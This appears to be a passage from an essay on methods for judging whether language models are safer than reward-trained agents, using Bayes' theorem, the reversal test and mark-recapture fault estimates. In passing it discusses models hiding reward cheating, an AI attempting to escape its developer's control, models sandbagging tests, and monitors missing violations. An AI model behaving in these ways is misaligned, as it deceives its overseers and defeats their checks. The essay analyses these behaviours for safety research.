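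A later reviewer of Ruthenis's post objected that a system trained to predict what people write might learn to pursue goals, because people pursue goals. The reviewer also thought that current systems probably share some important abilities with the human brain, so studying them must reveal something. In the discussion, Ruthenis conceded that his title might be inaccurate, though he mostly stood by it. He accepted that current systems provide evidence about how training pressures work, but doubted whether the limits of their thinking would also apply to AGI.

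The reviewer agreed with him on one important point. The theories that predict a catastrophe from advanced AI also predict that current AI will behave fairly well, because it rarely makes decisions in which a mistake would be catastrophic. Bayes' theorem shows why good behaviour then proves little:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | theory A) / P(evidence | theory B)

Suppose someone considers "advanced AI will be dangerous" and "advanced AI will be safe" equally likely. If today's chatbots have a 90% chance of behaving well under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second, seeing them behave well lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to about 48%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance under the first theory, and a 20% chance under the second, that models given more reward training will hide their cheating. Finding that they do would raise the probability of danger from 50%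 to 80%. Current systems can therefore provide useful evidence, but mostly through experiments where the two theories predict very different results.

Familiarity can make a technology seem well tested when little of the experience with it is relevant. Suppose a model completes ten million ordinary tasks without trying to escape its developer's control, but only one task in a million offers a real chance to escape. The record then contains only ten relevant trials. If *p* is the rate at which the model tries to escape when it has a real chance, the record is compatible at the usual 95% level with any *p* up to about 26%, the value at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰ falls to 0.05.

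Without data, people can fill the gap with whatever example comes to mind. Ruthenis points to humans' ruthless conflict over small differences, while Byrnes treats humans as evidence that some reward function can produce a general intelligence that cares about others. Both observations are true, but neither shows how often a deliberately designed AI would turn out ruthless or caring. Ruthenis also places the burden of proof on anyone who says that language models can become AGI. That is a reasonable way to organise a debate, but an opponent's failure to prove that claim doesn't make the successor any more dangerous.

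### Overrating new designs and visible faults

Critics of language models can make the opposite mistakes. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a paper on status quo bias, notes that people who oppose a change can accuse its supporters of a bias towards the new.

New designs look better than they are partly because of how people choose them. Researchers think of many ideas and promote the ones that look safest on paper. Some of these are safe, but others only look safe because their inventors missed something, so the most attractive proposal will usually turn out somewhat less safe than it looked. The same effect made the lowest of three honest estimates average 6.25% when the true risk was 10%. It also inflated the 2023 hopes for language model agents. If a proposal's supporters describe how it works but not how it would fail, that is a reason for caution.

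A different error is to treat a long list of known faults as a sign of bad design, when it may have more to do with heavy use and an open developer. In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, Huber argued that lawsuits tend to target risks that scientists know something about, even though the better people understand a risk, the less serious it is likely to be. Likewise, a reproducible fault in a language model may be easier to manage than an unnoticed fault in another design.

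There is a way to estimate how many faults remain hidden, borrowed from ecologists who count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. Two teams search a system independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ faults, and *m* of these are the same, then

total number of faults ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams find 12 and 10 faults in a language model, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15, of which they have found 14. In a prototype of a new design, they find 4 and 5, with 1 in common. The estimated total is 20, so 12 are still hidden, although the prototype's published list is shorter. These figures are invented, and numbers this small would give only a rough estimate. The method fails if both teams use the same tests, because they will then find and miss the same faults. It counts faults without measuring how serious they are, and it needs at least a working prototype.

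Language models' known faults still count against them. A critic may be right that their failures reveal a defect no developer can fix, and a new design may lack that defect. An advocate who dismisses every incident as "a known problem" makes as serious a mistake as a critic who treats a clean record as proof of safety.

### Reversing the direction of change

The claim that language models are safer than reward-trained agents is a good test case for methods of finding bias. Bostrom and Ord developed one such method, the reversal test, for the debate about increasing human intelligence. It applies when someone thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse. If she thinks that lowering it would also make things worse, she has to explain why its present value is better than those nearby. Most values are not the best nearby, so without an explanation she may simply be favouring what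 exists.

The amount of reward training in a language model can be raised or lowered, unlike a choice between two kinds of AI. Someone who says that more would be dangerous should therefore consider whether less would be safer. Brandes and Byrnes could answer yes, since both think that reward is the source of much of the danger, so their view passes this test. A company that calls its present level safe but rejects both more and less needs to explain why the present level is better than either.

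The company could reasonably answer that a model with no feedback training might be worse at refusing dangerous requests, so the safest amount could lie above zero. But it still has to show that the amount it uses is near the best. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have brought some human traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, close to their best value. Competition between AI companies doesn't ensure the same for feedback training, because it rewards useful products whether or not they are safe. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the burden of changing, or a small chance of a very bad result, can justify keeping things as they are.

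Their double reversal test takes account of these drawbacks and risks. They imagine that a poison in the water supply reduces everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent treatment to restore it. Years later the poison disappears, and the treatment will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. If it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, greater intelligence was probably worth having from the start.

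Suppose a fault in widely used software halves the effect of reward training, and companies double the amount of training to compensate. Engineers then fix the fault, so every new model gets twice the effect. Someone who thinks today's level is best should want companies to cut the training back. If she would let the stronger effect continue, her objection to more reward training probably came from a preference for the familiar.

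Neither test can show that a view is true. A person who opposes all reward training would pass both, however weak her reasons. The tests also can't detect a bias towards new technology, and Bostrom and Ord say the tests are less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, as a change of paradigm would be. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord claimed, and that people can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

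### Exchanging the labels

A simpler check is to swap the names of the two technologies and see whether the argument is still convincing. Readers of Davis Kingsley's 2019 post *Reversal Tests in Argument and Debate* discussed the similar habit of asking whether one would accept the same reasoning if it supported the other side. One reader pointed out that, unlike Bostrom and Ord's test, this habit needs no quantity to raise or lower.

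The table sorts some common reasons for preferring language models by whether they would still hold if reward-trained agents had become the leading products in 2022 and language models were new and untested.

| Reason for preferring language models | If reward-trained agents had come first |
|---|---|
| Millions of people have used them | It would favour the agents |
| Developers already know many of their faults | It would favour the agents |
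| They learned habits from human text | It would still favour language models, if those habits are good |
| People can read much of their reasoning | It would still favour them, if the agents reasoned without text |
| Reward-trained agents cheat to raise their scores | It would count against both, since language models trained by reward also cheat |

The reasons in the top two rows concern which technology came first. They may justify keeping language models for now, but they weaken as people gain experience with the alternative. An argument for preferring language models in the long term has to rely on the middle two rows, and both describe properties that developers can remove.

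Evaluators could also judge records of two AI systems at work without knowing which design produced which. The brewer Schlitz ran a blind test of this kind in 1980, serving its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 committed Budweiser drinkers. According to Samuelson and Zeckhauser, about half preferred Schlitz in such tests.

However, hiding the names can remove useful information. A blind evaluator wouldn't know if a system had been trained for months on tasks that rewarded cheating, which would be a good reason to distrust a polite transcript. People also may not act on the result of a blind test. Coca-Cola's new recipe won blind taste tests by a large margin in the 1980s, but the old one later outsold it by three to one.

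### Letting the other side write its case

People who reject a design tend to describe it badly, so a fair comparison should include a case written by somebody who wants to build it. That person should choose which version of the design is compared and list the safeguards it would have. Before anyone estimates a risk, each side should confirm that the other has described its position correctly.

An advocate of reward-trained agents might argue that an agent trained only in simulated factories has never learned to flatter, threaten or recruit people, because it has never read anything people wrote. She could cite Bengio's worry that an AI trained to imitate people learns human drives such as self-preservation. She might add that such an agent could not have organised hundreds of other agents through written messages, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

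An advocate of language models could fairly reply that the two systems aren't comparable in capability, because a factory agent can't do most of the work that language models do. But this reply shows that "reward-trained agent" covers at least two comparators. Language models might be more dangerous than a narrow industrial agent and still safer than a brain-like AGI that learned everything from reward, so the original claim needs a specific comparator.

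This check can't reveal a mistake that both sides share, such as overlooking the same hazard. The invited author will have her own stake in the outcome, and may be more persuasive than her opponent. Some alternatives have no advocate, for the reason Huber gave about products that never reach the shops. Specialists in an alternative don't always support it either. Few people know more about brain-like AGI than Byrnes, who thinks it would probably be a disaster given what we know now.

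### Naming the findings that would end the preference

An advocate should also write down, before seeing the results, what would make her give up her preference. Otherwise she can treat good behaviour as evidence that language models are safe, and bad behaviour as a useful warning that will make them safer. Probability theory forbids this. Suppose she is 70% confident that language models are safer, expects a 75% chance that an audit will find no serious violations, and says that a clean audit would raise her confidence to 80%. Her confidence after a bad audit, *x*, then has to satisfy

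0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × *x* = 70%

so *x* is 40%. If she would drop only to 65%, either the clean audit deserves less credit than she gives it or the bad one deserves more attention.

The conditions should cover changes to the technology as well as discoveries about it, since a verdict can become outdated without any new incident. The thresholds in this table are only examples, and people who know the tests would have to choose better ones.

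| What the preference relies on | Finding that would end it | Change that would suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Monitors miss over half of planted violations in two successive models | Opaque serial depth doubles |
| Habits learned from people | Language models break rules as often as equally capable agents trained without human text | Developers double the share of computing spent on reward training |
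| Testing before release | Violations in use are ten times as common as in tests | Models keep learning after release |

Suspending the preference means that nobody relies on the old comparison until somebody has repeated it. This directly addresses the problem in Ruthenis's scenario, because the researcher would have to re-examine the reasons for her conclusion after each listed change. Somebody other than the developer should decide whether a condition has been met, and the conditions should be public so that an advocate can't quietly loosen them.

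Dropping the preference for the current technology would not mean that the successor was safe, and people might reasonably prefer neither. The conditions for dropping it also depend on tests that a model may be able to fool by deliberately underperforming. An advocate can make these conditions useless by choosing thresholds that no plausible result would reach, so a critic should help set the thresholds.

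Even honest conditions for abandoning a technology cover only the hazards someone has thought of. In 1930 Kettering could have promised to abandon CFCs if they proved flammable or poisonous, and kept that promise while they depleted the ozone layer. A review on a fixed date, even if no condition has been met, would at least let people with newer knowledge add conditions.
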